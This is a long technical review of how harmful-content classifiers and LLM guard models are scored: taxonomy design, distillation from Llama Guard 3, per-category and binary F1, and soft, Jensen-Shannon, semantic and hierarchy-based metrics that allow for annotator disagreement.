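These recall figures don't measure whether a system names the right category. A system that labelled every hate speech prompt as self-harm would still score 100 percent on hate speech.

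### Seven categories and 6,361 prompts

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026), by da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, did test the naming of categories. The team set out to build guard models small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. They used distillation, in which a large "teacher" model labels the training data and small "students" learn to reproduce its labels.

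The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The six student models trained on these labels ranged from one that counts words and letter sequences to a language model with half a billion parameters.

The team built the seven-category taxonomy by merging the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a publicly available safety standard from the industry group MLCommons. For example, violent crime and weapons became "physical harm", and privacy and intellectual property became "sensitive information". The team also made two categories broader than the standard. One of them, "harmful advice", covers bad medical, legal or financial advice, as the standard does, plus other harm that takes the form of advice.

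The test set has 6,361 prompts: 1,585 for development, 1,176 from AILuminate (76 to 300 per category), 3,000 with adversarial wording, and 600 harmless ones. The 5,761 harmful prompts came from other public benchmarks. The researchers mapped each benchmark's categories onto their own seven and dropped another 441 prompts whose categories had no counterpart. They took the harmless prompts from the same public datasets as the training data and set them aside before training. The teacher played no part in labelling any of them.

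The AILuminate part is the most balanced, and the team reports F1 for each category on it.

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3, 8B (teacher) | Llama Guard 3, 1B | Qwen2.5 student, 0.5B | DistilBERT student, 0.066B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
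| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Macro F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

The teacher's macro F1 of 0.556 combines a mean of 0.68 on the top four categories with a mean of 0.40 on the bottom three. The Qwen student also averages 0.40 on the bottom three, but 0.58 on the top four.

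All 1,176 prompts in this part are harmful, so the macro F1 penalizes a model for labeling harmful prompts "safe" but not for flagging harmless ones. The student that counts words and letters had the highest macro F1 of the six, 0.529, but it flagged 25 percent of the 600 harmless prompts, compared with 5 percent for the teacher.

### High precision with weak naming

The researchers also reduced each model's answer to a decision to block the prompt or let it pass. On the whole test set, the teacher blocked 4,241 of the 5,761 harmful prompts and 29 of the 600 harmless ones, for a precision of 4,241 ÷ 4,270 = 0.993. The two students in this comparison also had a precision above 0.98.

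Da Cruz Filho and colleagues see no conflict between these figures and a macro F1 near 0.5, because deciding whether a text is harmful is easier than naming the harm. If a model blocks a fraud request as "harmful advice", the correct block raises its precision, but the wrong category lowers its macro F1.

The precision is also high because harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones by almost ten to one in the test set. A program that blocked everything would have a precision of 5,761 ÷ 6,361 = 0.91. If only 1 percent of a service's prompts were harmful, and the teacher blocked the same shares of harmful and harmless prompts as in the test, its precision would be about 0.13. Its precision in real use would probably be higher, because the team deliberately chose many harmless test prompts that look dangerous. Still, the claim that these models almost never block harmless text depends on the test's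 unusual mix of prompts.

Recall was much lower. The teacher missed 1,520 harmful prompts, 26 percent of the total. Every model's most common error on harmful prompts was to answer "safe", not to choose a neighbouring category.

The harmful prompts that the teacher missed lower its macro F1, but they don't fully explain the low score. If the teacher had put every blocked prompt in the right category and its misses had been spread evenly across categories, each category's F1 would have been 2 × 0.736 ÷ (1 + 0.736) = 0.85. Its actual macro F1 was between 0.55 and 0.59 on the three harmful parts of the test set, so the misses must be uneven, or many blocked prompts must have the wrong category, or both.

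### Is the taxonomy the limit?

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy limits these scores, not model size. Their main evidence comes from the harmful advice category, where the 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-million-parameter student both had an F1 of about 0.20 and recall near 0.14 on the full test set. They argue that when models of such different sizes and designs fail on the same category, the simplest explanation is the category itself.

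The errors fit this reading. Models usually labelled harmful advice "safe", because it doesn't sound harmful by itself, or "illicit acts", because it was about such an act. The researchers think their own wide definition is to blame. Advice on how to launder money fits both categories, and the definitions separate the two only by whether the text reads as guidance or as instructions. The researchers propose limiting the harmful advice category to the standard's specialised advice and labelling advice on committing an act as that act. Models also mislabelled violent crime as nonviolent and the reverse, and the researchers recommend clearer guidance for annotators on that distinction.

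The shared failures are weaker evidence than they look, because every student learned from the labels of the teacher, Llama Guard 3. If the teacher marked harmful advice as safe, the students learned to do the same. The only other model in the comparison, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, belongs to the teacher's family. So the study compares models of several sizes but, in effect, only one interpretation of the categories. The researchers call the teacher a ceiling because the students inherit its blind spots.

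Nobody checked the translation of the benchmarks' categories against human judgment. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that an error would affect all models alike and leave their ranking unchanged. However, they also take a category in which all models do badly as evidence of a vague definition, and faulty gold labels would produce the same pattern. If a benchmark's "fraud advice" prompts had been put in the wrong category, every competent model would fail on them too.

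The AILuminate part offers a rough check on the effect of the wide definition. Judging by its category sizes, it has about 100 prompts for each of the standard's 12 hazards, none of which covers the wider kind of advice. Its 76 harmful-advice prompts must therefore come from the narrow category that the researchers want to return to. The teacher's F1 on them was 0.42, compared with about 0.20 on the full test set. This fits the claim that the wider definition makes the problem worse, though mistranslated labels from the other benchmarks could also explain the gap. Because 0.42 is still low, narrowing the definition would probably not solve the problem.

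The sensitive-information category joins privacy with intellectual property, although a request for someone's home address has little in common with a request to copy a protected work. The researchers merged some hazards because public training data was scarce and others because they seemed to share features. A low F1 for a merged category doesn't show which of its parts the model classifies poorly.

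Tests on other guard models suggest that the weakness in at least one category comes partly from the Llama Guard family. In the study, models mistook hate and defamation for safe content more often than any other category. Waibl and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 flagged only 42 percent of hate speech prompts, its lowest result in any category, while 11 of their 24 systems flagged at least 82 percent of the same prompts. Guard models can therefore recognise hate speech, at least in these prompts, which exclude borderline cases and defamation. Llama Guard 4 is also a newer model than the teacher.

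Training choices also changed the scores a lot. When a 4-million-parameter student was trained without extra weight on rare categories, its macro F1 on the AILuminate part fell from 0.42 to 0.25. Its F1 for self-harm, the rarest kind of harm in the training data, fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Harmful advice also scored 0.20, but the low self-harm score clearly came from the detector. This was a single training run, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

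The test also gave no credit for a second correct category. Every test prompt has exactly one gold category, and only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the main training data have two. Some students could assign several categories to one prompt, and did so on 4.5 to 8.2 percent of the prompts they flagged. If a student labelled the money-laundering advice as both harmful advice and an illicit act, one of the two labels counted as an error.

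All ten authors are affiliated with Quickium, a Brazilian company that has a classifier of this kind in production. The conclusion that model size isn't the limit is convenient for a company that builds small models. But they blame their own taxonomy, and they acknowledge that their student models don't surpass Llama Guard 3.

The study shows that the harmful advice category is badly defined, but not that the taxonomy limits scores in general. Two more tests would help settle the matter. People who didn't build the taxonomy could label a sample from the weak categories to show whether readers can agree on them. A strong model from another family could also classify the test prompts, given the seven definitions. If it did well on harmful advice, the teacher's blind spots would be the better explanation.

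### Disjoint categories with one fixed question each

Other teams have tried to remove the ambiguity before testing. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard model that answers yes/no questions about a text. An operator can write any question, so the model isn't tied to one list of categories.

For the test, the team designed a taxonomy of 52 narrow categories, grouped into 26 subcategories and 12 broad classes, and wrote one fixed question for each of the 90 entries. Neighbouring categories must not overlap and must differ in the type of harm, not its severity. They have concrete names, such as "account takeover".

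A language model wrote the test texts in pairs, with one text that fits the target category and another that fits a neighbouring category but not the target. A second language model checked the texts, and the team discarded those with the wrong label. The guard model answers the same question about both texts in a pair. For example, it must answer yes to a question about physical harm when a text describes an assault, and no when the text describes a kidnapping. A model that recognises harm in general but can't tell the kinds apart will fail on the second text.

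Calvi and colleagues report F1 for each category and ten guard models. The table gives a selection, in percent.

| Category | Llama Guard 4, 12B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | Shieldstral, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 80.1 | 72.1 | 93.4 | 87.8 |
| Hate speech | 89.2 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 94.6 |
| Discrimination | 47.2 | 71.2 | 94.5 | 90.8 |
| Bullying | 52.4 | 79.4 | 74.7 | 90.3 |
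| Personal attacks | 1.0 | 67.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| Doxxing | 48.9 | 40.5 | 93.4 | 87.5 |
| Suicide promotion | 97.8 | 72.7 | 97.3 | 91.1 |
| Health risks | 0.0 | 70.4 | 98.2 | 95.4 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard, from OpenAI, and Shieldstral both accept a written policy, while Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories. Of the ten models tested, the four that accept a policy scored between 86 and 96 percent on the broad class of hate and harassment, and the six with fixed categories scored between 4 and 74 percent. Size mattered much less, since the 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral easily beat the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4's near-zero scores probably occur where it has no category for the harm, as with Azure and cyber attacks.

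These results give da Cruz Filho and colleagues some support, because small models can tell dozens of harms apart when the categories are clear and the model is asked the right question. But the test also removed ambiguity from the texts. The team instructed the language model to keep the neighbouring harm out of each text, and threw away texts that the checking model labelled differently. Real posts aren't filtered this way, and one post can describe two harms, since many kidnappings involve an assault.

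The yes/no format also makes the scores look higher than those of a seven-way choice. Before safety training, the underlying language model answered no to every item in the validation set and was right on 37.8 percent. The correct answer was yes for the other 62.2 percent, so a program that always answered yes would have had an F1 of 77 percent on that set. Shieldstral scored 88.7 percent there and 91.3 percent on the separate test set.

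Even in this design, the definitions cause problems. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest overall F1, 94.1 percent, and scored 90.1 on hate speech and 94.5 on discrimination, but only 65.0 on "group attacks", the subcategory that contains both. ShieldGemma, a Google model that also accepts a policy, scored 93.4 on hate speech and 95.8 on discrimination but 67.3 on group attacks, while Shieldstral scored 93.9 on group attacks. A model that can recognise hate speech and discrimination should also be able to recognise group attacks, so the wording of the group attacks question is a likely cause of the low scores.

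The rule against overlap also applies only between subcategories of the same category. "Identity theft" belongs to privacy violations and "identity deception" to property crime, so models are never tested on telling them apart, even though using a stolen passport to open a bank account could fit both.

The scores measure agreement with the language models that wrote and checked the texts. Waibl and colleagues found that a guard model may also score higher on texts written by a related model. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected 97 percent of their harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had generated. After they had a different model paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts, the small model's score fell to 94 percent, while no other system's score changed much. Calvi and colleagues used different language models for the test texts than for the training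 texts, which reduces this risk, but people might still label the texts differently.

Choi and colleagues remove ambiguous texts by voting. Three language models from different companies assigned each text to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful", and the team kept a text only if at least two models chose the same label. They therefore dropped texts that all three models labeled harmful but placed in different categories. This filter removed 4.8 percent of the texts written for the three specialist fields. Experts then checked the finance part of the test set, and their labels agreed closely with the models' labels (kappa of 0.89 for prompts).

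As in the earlier examples of dropping disputed posts, this filter makes the gold labels cleaner and the test easier. It is also an odd choice here, because Choi and colleagues' guard model only labels texts safe or unsafe, so texts that are clearly harmful but hard to categorize would have been useful for testing it.

### Twenty-three categories and one score

Nandwana and colleagues kept a real platform's complicated categories in their benchmark, RobloxGuard-Eval, which contains 2,872 pairs of a prompt and a language model's response. Three policy experts labelled each pair, and a label counted only if two of them agreed. The 23 categories are "none" and 22 kinds of violation, including familiar harms such as hate speech and breaches of platform rules on soliciting donations and directing users to other sites.

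Despite this detail, the published result is again one binary F1 per model.

| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |

Four guard models score below 30 percent. Since 892 of the 2,872 pairs are violations, a program that flagged every pair would score 47 percent. Llama Guard 3 must have found very few violations, about 16 of the 892 if most of its flags were correct.

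The low scores partly reflect a failure to generalise to finer categories, as Nandwana and colleagues argue, but many of the violations are harmful only by Roblox's standards. The platform has many young users, and 295 of the 892 violations fall under real-world sensitive events, political figures, profanity or directing users off the platform. A general guard model that allows a comment about a politician is correct under its own taxonomy.

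Unfamiliar rules can't fully explain the general guard models' failure, because another 299 violations concern illegal goods, terrorism or hate speech, which those models also cover. Scores for each category would show how much of the failure came from unfamiliar rules and how much from missing ordinary harm. Roblox Guard scored only 20.3 percent when the team left out the synthetic training data, most of which the team had generated from Roblox's own policy. So its lead seems to come from learning the platform's rules, much as the sexism detectors gained from learning how the annotators applied their labels.

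A macro F1 over the 22 violations would be very unstable. Eight of the categories have eight examples or fewer each, and together their 33 examples would make up 36 percent of the score. Intellectual property has only one example, so a model's answer on it could move the average by 4.5 points.

### Borderline content as a label of its own

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, for texts that one platform would allow and another would remove. But the benchmarks have only two gold labels, so researchers must decide whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe before they can compute an F1.

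Waibl and colleagues count it as harmful. Under this strict setting, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9 percent of harmful prompts, the highest rate of all 24 systems, with no false alarms on 300 harmless ones. But the benchmark excludes borderline prompts, so the strict setting had little chance to cause false alarms. It would presumably cause some on real traffic.

Calvi and colleagues calculate F1 twice, counting controversial texts first as unsafe and then as safe, and publish the average. The average favours neither reading, but no operator would ever get that score, because a platform has to choose one setting. Publishing both figures would be more useful, since the gap between them would show how much a model's score depends on whether a platform treats controversial texts as unsafe.

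### Why scores from different taxonomies don't compare

Merging categories can change a detector's macro F1 without changing any of its answers. In the invented test set of 700 insults, 250 identity attacks and 50 threats, the detector had a macro F1 of 0.69. If insults and threats were merged into one category called "abuse", the detector would label 700 of the 750 abusive posts correctly and use the label 765 times. Its F1 for abuse would be 2 × 700 ÷ (750 + 765) = 0.92, and its F1 for identity attacks would stay at 0.76. Its macro F1 would rise to 0.84 because its weak performance on threats would no longer be scored separately.

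Llama Guard 3 had a macro F1 of 0.556 over seven merged categories, and Mo and colleagues measured 0.676 for a smaller Llama Guard over their 15. These scores don't show which model is better at naming harms, because Mo and colleagues used different categories and texts, scored categories only on harmful conversations, and had trained the smaller model on their own taxonomy.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted to include ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, but left them out because they judged that the categories didn't match well enough and that the results would reflect the translation between categories more than the models. Their caution is reasonable, but these independent guard models could have tested their conclusion about the taxonomy. Llama Guard 3 was easier to include because its hazard codes map onto the standard behind the seven categories, which may have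 given it an advantage.

Two methods in these studies avoid translating a model's answers. Waibl and colleagues ask every system only whether a prompt is harmful, then break down the results by their own categories. This works for any guard model and shows which harms it misses, but not whether it can name them. Calvi and colleagues ask models that accept a written policy the same question for each category, which tests whether they can name the harm. Models with fixed categories are still at a disadvantage because their makers defined the harms differently. A low score caused only by mismatched definitions still matters to a platform that wants to enforce its own rules, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at the task its makers trained it for.

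## Trials of scoring methods that allow for disagreement

Ordinary macro F1 gives a detector no credit for matching an outvoted annotator. Some researchers therefore score detectors against the annotators' votes instead of a single gold label, and others give partial credit for a related label. Easier remedies keep F1 and change the categories, the gold labels or the way a team reports its results.

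### Soft F1

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, replace the counts in F1 with shares. The human share of a class is the proportion of a post's annotators who chose it, and the detector's share is the probability it gives that class. The overlap is the smaller of the two. For one class,

soft F1 = 2 × sum of overlaps ÷ (sum of human shares + sum of detector's shares)

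where each sum runs over all posts. Soft macro F1 is the unweighted mean over classes. Soft micro F1 adds up the sums for all classes before dividing. When annotators never disagree and the detector is always certain, both equal the ordinary scores. The idea comes from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image may show both land and water.

Here is an invented set of four posts, with the share for insult before the slash and the share for threat after it.

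| Post | Annotators | Detector | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.8 / 1.2 | 3.1 / 0.9 | 2.7 / 0.8 |

Soft F1 is 2 × 2.7 ÷ (2.8 + 3.1) = 0.92 for insults and 2 × 0.8 ÷ (1.2 + 0.9) = 0.76 for threats, so soft macro F1 is 0.84. Soft micro F1 is 2 × 3.5 ÷ 8 = 0.88. Ordinary scoring uses only the top label, which for this detector is always "insult". The detector therefore misses the one gold threat, post D, so its F1 for threats is 0 and its macro F1 is 0.43.

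The higher number comes partly from the scale. A program that ignores the text and gives every post the average mix, 0.7 for insult and 0.3 for threat, would get a soft macro F1 of 0.76 on these posts. A soft score therefore means little unless the team also publishes the score of such a program.

### Jensen-Shannon scores

An older measure compares the two sets of shares by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. For annotators' shares a and detector's shares b, let m be the average of the two. Then

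JSD(a, b) = ½ × sum of aₖ × log₂(aₖ ÷ mₖ) + ½ × sum of bₖ × log₂(bₖ ÷ mₖ)

where the sums run over the classes k. The divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with nothing in common. Subtracting its average over all posts from 1 gives a score where higher is better.

The Jensen-Shannon score can stay high for a poor prediction. Kurniawan and colleagues give an example in which annotators split evenly between two labels and a detector assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The average of the two distributions is 0.35 and 0.65. The annotators' distribution diverges from this average by 0.068 and the detector's by 0.078, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these, 0.073. The score is therefore 0.93, while the overlap between the distributions is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70.

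A detector can score well even when it gets the label wrong. If four of five annotators see a threat, the fifth sees an insult, and the detector gives "threat" 0.4 and "insult" 0.6, the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.88 and the overlap is 0.60. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that in single-label tasks the average overlap, which they call soft accuracy, is never higher than the Jensen-Shannon score. Their proof uses the known bound that the overlap of two distributions is at most 1 minus their Jensen-Shannon divergence.

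The difference is largest when there are many classes. The table shows the scores of small language models that Kurniawan and colleagues trained on majority labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Macro F1 | Soft macro F1 | Soft micro F1 | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 2 | 0.581 | 0.676 | 0.883 | 0.941 |
| Offensive tweets | 2 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.811 | 0.921 |
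| Misogyny in Arabic | 2 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.769 |
| Moral sentiment on Reddit | 8 | 0.456 | 0.418 | 0.591 | 0.954 |
| Legal problems | 33 | 0.610 | 0.471 | 0.645 | 0.985 |

In the last two datasets a text can have several labels, and the Jensen-Shannon score is calculated for each class separately and then averaged. Most of the 33 areas of law don't apply to a given text, and a model gets nearly full marks for each one it correctly rules out. The soft F1 scores give no such credit, and on these two datasets soft macro F1 is lower than ordinary macro F1.

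### Why the study recommends soft micro F1

The study covered the five datasets in the table and a sixth on whether one sentence implies another, where 100 people had labelled each item. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 ways of training a model on disputed labels. The methods included training on majority labels, on soft labels, on every vote as a separate example, or directly on a soft metric, and building one model per annotator. The six metrics were accuracy (or micro F1), macro F1, the soft versions of both, the Jensen-Shannon score, and a measure of whether the model is unsure about the same texts as the annotators.

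Training on soft labels and training on every vote each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Most of the exceptions involved ordinary accuracy or F1. This fits the HateXplain result, where soft labels left accuracy unchanged.

The researchers used the judgments of practising lawyers to decide which metric to trust. Each lawyer read a description of a legal problem, chose the relevant areas of law, and then saw the answers of two models trained in different ways and picked the more accurate one. The researchers used about 1,200 such comparisons to rank the training methods, then calculated how closely each metric's scores followed that ranking.

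| Metric | Correlation, small model | Correlation, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.804 | 0.343 |
| Micro F1 | 0.787 | 0.002 |
| Macro F1 | 0.774 | 0.087 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.753 | 0.213 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| Matching uncertainty | 0.339 | 0.125 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and the Jensen-Shannon score are among the best metrics, and they advise teams to emphasise soft micro F1 because people can understand it. In a single-label task, soft micro F1 is the share of the annotators' judgements that the model predicted correctly, so a score of 0.70 means it predicted 70 percent of them correctly.

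The evidence for preferring the micro version to the macro one is thin. For the small model, the two correlations differ by 0.05, and each is calculated from 13 training methods. The Jensen-Shannon score came fifth out of six for that model, although the paper describes it as consistently among the strongest. For the larger model, none of the correlations was statistically significant. The researchers note that they ran this test on only one dataset, which they can't release because it contains confidential requests for help.

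The test also suits micro averaging. The lawyers judged one text at a time and were not asked whether a model could recognise the rarest areas of law, so common areas probably dominated their ranking, just as common classes dominate a micro score.

On the Brexit data, soft micro F1 was 0.88 and soft macro F1 was 0.68, a gap that comes from the weaker class. When the researchers trained a small model to maximise soft micro F1 on that data, it gave hate speech a probability of zero for every test post. They attribute this to class imbalance, and training on soft macro F1 avoided the problem. A team that cares about rare harms should report soft macro F1 as its main score, with soft micro F1 beside it.

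### Too few votes, and whose votes

Soft scores need many annotators per post. If 70 percent of people would call a post hateful, a perfect detector gives it 0.7. With only a few annotators, the observed share will usually differ from 0.7, and the detector loses points for the difference.

| Annotators per post | Average overlap for the perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.90 |
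| 100 | 0.96 |

With small panels, a detector can also score higher by ignoring minority views. If 10 percent of people would see a threat in a post, a panel of five will include none of them 59 percent of the time. A detector that outputs the true share, 0.1, gets an average overlap of 0.88, while one that outputs 0 gets 0.90. In a large test set full of such posts, the detector that outputs 0 gets the higher soft micro F1.

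*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) cites a recommendation to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per text, because adding more rarely changes the results. Most harmful-language datasets have three to five.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, answer the objection about cost. They argue that data with many votes per text is rare because the field has standardised on single labels, and that even a modest number of votes helps. On a politeness dataset with 6.7 annotators per text, a model trained on soft labels was as accurate as one trained on majority labels (both 52 percent), and its predicted shares were closer to the annotators' (a divergence of 0.361, compared with 0.430). They concede that such data is still scarce and usually more expensive.

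Their larger claim is that when people legitimately disagree, the mix of annotators' labels is the correct answer, not a noisy estimate of one. Their experiments can't settle this because they measure success by closeness to that mix. None of their three datasets concerns harmful language; one contains sentence pairs and another contains ambiguous photographs.

The argument for soft labels depends mostly on whether annotators disagree legitimately. Some votes are mistakes, and a soft label preserves those along with real differences of opinion. A soft label also depends on who voted. If a group that recognises a certain kind of threat makes up 5 percent of the annotators, a soft label will record the threat as 5 percent likely, though a majority vote would not record it at all.

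### The Learning with Disagreements contests

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) contests have tested soft scoring since 2021. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe all three editions in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

| Edition | Subject matter | Main measures | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Language tasks, image classification and humour | Cross-entropy against soft labels | More than 100 downloads, few entries |
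| 2023 | Hate speech, misogyny and offensive language | Cross-entropy and F1 | More than 130 groups registered, 30 submitted |
| 2025 | Irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference | Distances between shares, and errors on individual annotators' labels | 53 people registered, 15 teams submitted |

The 2023 edition, the one closest to subcategories of harm, drew the most entries and kept F1 alongside the soft measure. The 2025 edition dropped F1 and had no harmful-language data, and the LeWiDi (2025) website has announced none since. Uptake has therefore been modest.

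The organisers stopped using cross-entropy because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For labels without an order they now use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and human shares. In a single-label task this is equivalent to soft accuracy, since the overlap equals 1 minus half the distance. On the irony data, the best system had a distance of 0.422, or an overlap of 0.79. A baseline that ignored the text and always predicted the most frequent mix of labels in the training data had a distance of 0.518, or an overlap of 0.74.

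In a second task in 2025, systems had to predict each annotator's label. On irony, only one team did significantly better than always giving the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9 percent against 31.6 percent. The three best teams overall built their soft labels by predicting individual annotators' labels and adding up the results. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't test how systems would handle new annotators.

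The organisers think the field still needs to work out how best to evaluate such systems. The upper limit of one of their distance measures depends on the dataset, so its scores cannot be compared between datasets.

### Partial credit for related labels

Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic F1 Scores*, keep the gold labels but soften the penalty for a near miss. Their method needs a similarity table S, which gives every pair of labels a value from 0 to 1. For a post with predicted labels P and gold labels T,

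semantic precision = average, over each label p in P, of the highest S(p, t) for any t in T

semantic recall = average, over each label t in T, of the highest S(t, p) for any p in P

and the post's Semantic F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the table gives 0.6 to insult and identity attack and 0.3 to insult and threat. A post has the gold labels identity attack and threat, and the detector answers only "insult". Precision is 0.6, recall is (0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.45, and Semantic F1 is 0.51. Ordinary F1 would be 0.

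The macro version works class by class:

- TP adds up, over the posts that the detector put in the class, the similarity between the class and the closest gold label.
- FP adds up 1 minus that similarity over the same posts.
- FN adds up, over the posts whose gold labels include the class, 1 minus the similarity between the class and the closest predicted label.

The class score is 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN), and the macro score is the mean of the class scores. The micro score sums TP, FP and FN over all classes before applying the same formula. If different labels have no similarity, every version reduces to ordinary F1.

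Partial credit can hide mistakes that matter. In the invented test set of 700 insults, 250 identity attacks and 50 threats, the detector called 30 of the threats insults. If insult and threat have a similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs of different labels have 0, the sums for threats are TP = 17.5, FP = 7.5 and FN = 20. The F1 for threats rises from 0.40 to 0.56 and macro F1 from 0.69 to 0.75, although the detector still misses 35 of the 50 threats.

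Semantic macro F1 would at least fall noticeably, from 0.75 to 0.60, if the detector also mislabelled as insults the 15 threats it had recognised. Semantic micro F1 would fall only from 0.868 to 0.860.

The table also cannot make one direction of error count as worse than the other. When a post has one gold label and one predicted label, swapping them only exchanges precision and recall. Calling a threat an insult therefore lowers the score on that post exactly as much as calling an insult a threat, whatever numbers the table contains.

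The score also depends on how a team builds the similarity table. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest building it from distances between labels, correlations from other data, or steps in a hierarchy, though they didn't test hierarchies. They rescale correlations from 0 to 1, which gives two unrelated labels a similarity of 0.5. If every pair in the invented test set had that value, macro F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.82, even though the table would contain no information about which harms are alike. The researchers reply that detectors would be ranked much the same way, which is probably true, but the scores couldn't be compared with ordinary ones.

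Their tests covered simulated labels, emotions and moral foundations (basic moral concerns such as care or loyalty). In one simulation they arranged 24 labels in a circle and made predictors miss by one to eight steps. Ordinary F1 hardly changed with the size of the miss and sometimes rose, while Semantic F1 fell steadily. Semantic F1 kept its advantage when the researchers added a lot of random noise to the table, but lost it when they shuffled the rows. These results show that the formula works as intended when the table is right, but they can't show that anyone could write the right table for harmful language.

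In another simulation, which is more worrying for that purpose, the researchers placed labels on two separate rings and used a table that wrongly treated the rings as neighbours. Semantic F1 no longer detected when a prediction landed on the wrong ring. Insults and threats share much of their vocabulary, so a table built from word statistics could contain the same error. Chochlakis and colleagues give the example of "doctor" and "patient", which often occur together but which a medical classifier must not confuse.

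Their most useful test on real data checked whether the score predicts performance on a practical task. Six language models labelled the emotions in conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and a simple program used those labels to predict who would donate more. With one set of emotion labels, the models' semantic macro F1 on a separate emotion dataset tracked the quality of these predictions almost perfectly, while ordinary macro F1 didn't track it at all. However, six models is a small sample, and the advantage was less clear in the other settings, where Semantic F1 was at least as good as ordinary macro F1.

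They also used it to decide when to stop training a model. On the test data, this did better than stopping by ordinary F1 in 13 of 21 comparisons, but only two of those differences were statistically significant. Stopping by ordinary F1 did better on the largest set of emotions.

A harmful-language version would need an equivalent of the donation test. The obvious one is to check whether moderators take fewer wrong actions when they use detectors with a higher Semantic F1. An example of a wrong action is issuing a warning where the rules require a referral to the police. The similarity values should come from people who know the consequences of confusing each pair of labels, and pairs such as threat and insult might need a value of 0 even though they seem similar. Chochlakis and colleagues warn that people from different cultures judge similarity differently and recommend collecting ratings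 from the population that a system will serve.

### Merging and hierarchies

The simplest way to stop penalising a confusion between two categories is to merge them, but the change in macro F1 doesn't reliably show whether the merger was sensible. In the invented test set, the detector confuses insults and identity attacks 105 times, and insults and threats 35 times. Merging insults with identity attacks leaves macro F1 at 0.69, the average of 0.98 for the merged class and 0.40 for threats. Merging insults with threats raises it to 0.84, even though the detector confuses them less often.

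A better test is whether a moderator would treat the two kinds of post the same way. If so, merging them loses little. If not, as with criticism of a government and hostility towards a people, the team needs a clearer definition instead. The official hierarchy may not help in choosing which categories to merge either, since the pairs that systems confused most in the 2023 sexism contest belonged to different parent categories.

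A team can also keep all its subcategories and score errors by their place in the hierarchy. EXIST, a yearly contest on detecting sexism in social networks, does this for memes and videos. Its organisers consider F1 "not ideal" here because it penalises a confusion between two kinds of sexism as much as calling a sexist meme harmless. Their official measure is the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), and Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, give the formula:

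ICM = 2 × IC(predicted) + 2 × IC(gold) − 3 × IC(predicted and gold together)

IC is information content, which is larger for rarer categories. A category containing half of all items has 1 bit, one containing an eighth has 3 bits, and one containing a thirty-second has 5 bits. When two subcategories are combined, the information in their shared parent counts only once.

Suppose half the memes in a set are sexist, so the labels "sexist" and "not sexist" each carry 1 bit of information. One meme has the gold label "stereotyping", which applies to an eighth of all memes.

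| Detector's answer | Share of memes | Calculation | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 1/8 | 6 + 6 − 9 | 3 |
| Objectification | 1/8 | 6 + 6 − 15 | −3 |
| Not sexist | 1/2 | 2 + 6 − 12 | −4 |
| Sexual violence | 1/32 | 10 + 6 − 21 | −5 |

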